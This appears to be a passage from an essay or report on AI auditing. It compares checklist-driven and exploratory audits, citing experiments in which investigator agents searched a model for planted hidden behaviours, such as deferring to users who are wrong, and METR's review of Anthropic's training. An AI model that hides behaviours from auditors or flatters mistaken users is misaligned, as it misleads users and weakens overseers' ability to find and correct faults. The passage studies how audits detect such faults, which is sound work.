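Investigators who follow a prepared list may also overlook things they would otherwise have noticed. Sheshadri and colleagues gave some of their agents summaries of conversations that another program had conducted from a fixed set of instructions. These agents identified one hidden behaviour, deferring to users who were wrong, in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for agents without the summaries. But they identified another, an unusual concern for animal welfare, in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 for agents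 without them. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often, and half of them used those questions to ask about ideas from the summaries. Human experts may be harder to distract, so this is only suggestive evidence about audits by people.

Brundage and colleagues want audits to allow some exploration. They consider loosely structured red-teaming essential for finding new kinds of failure, and think auditors should be able to widen their inquiry as they learn more. A team could reasonably call its open-ended search an evaluation and its later check of the developer's claims an audit.

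But fixed questions can also uncover things nobody expected. METR had a list of assumptions and asked for evidence, which led Anthropic to discover that its training might have put more pressure on the model's reasoning than it had thought. Someone exploring the finished model might never have noticed, because the evidence was in how Anthropic had trained it.
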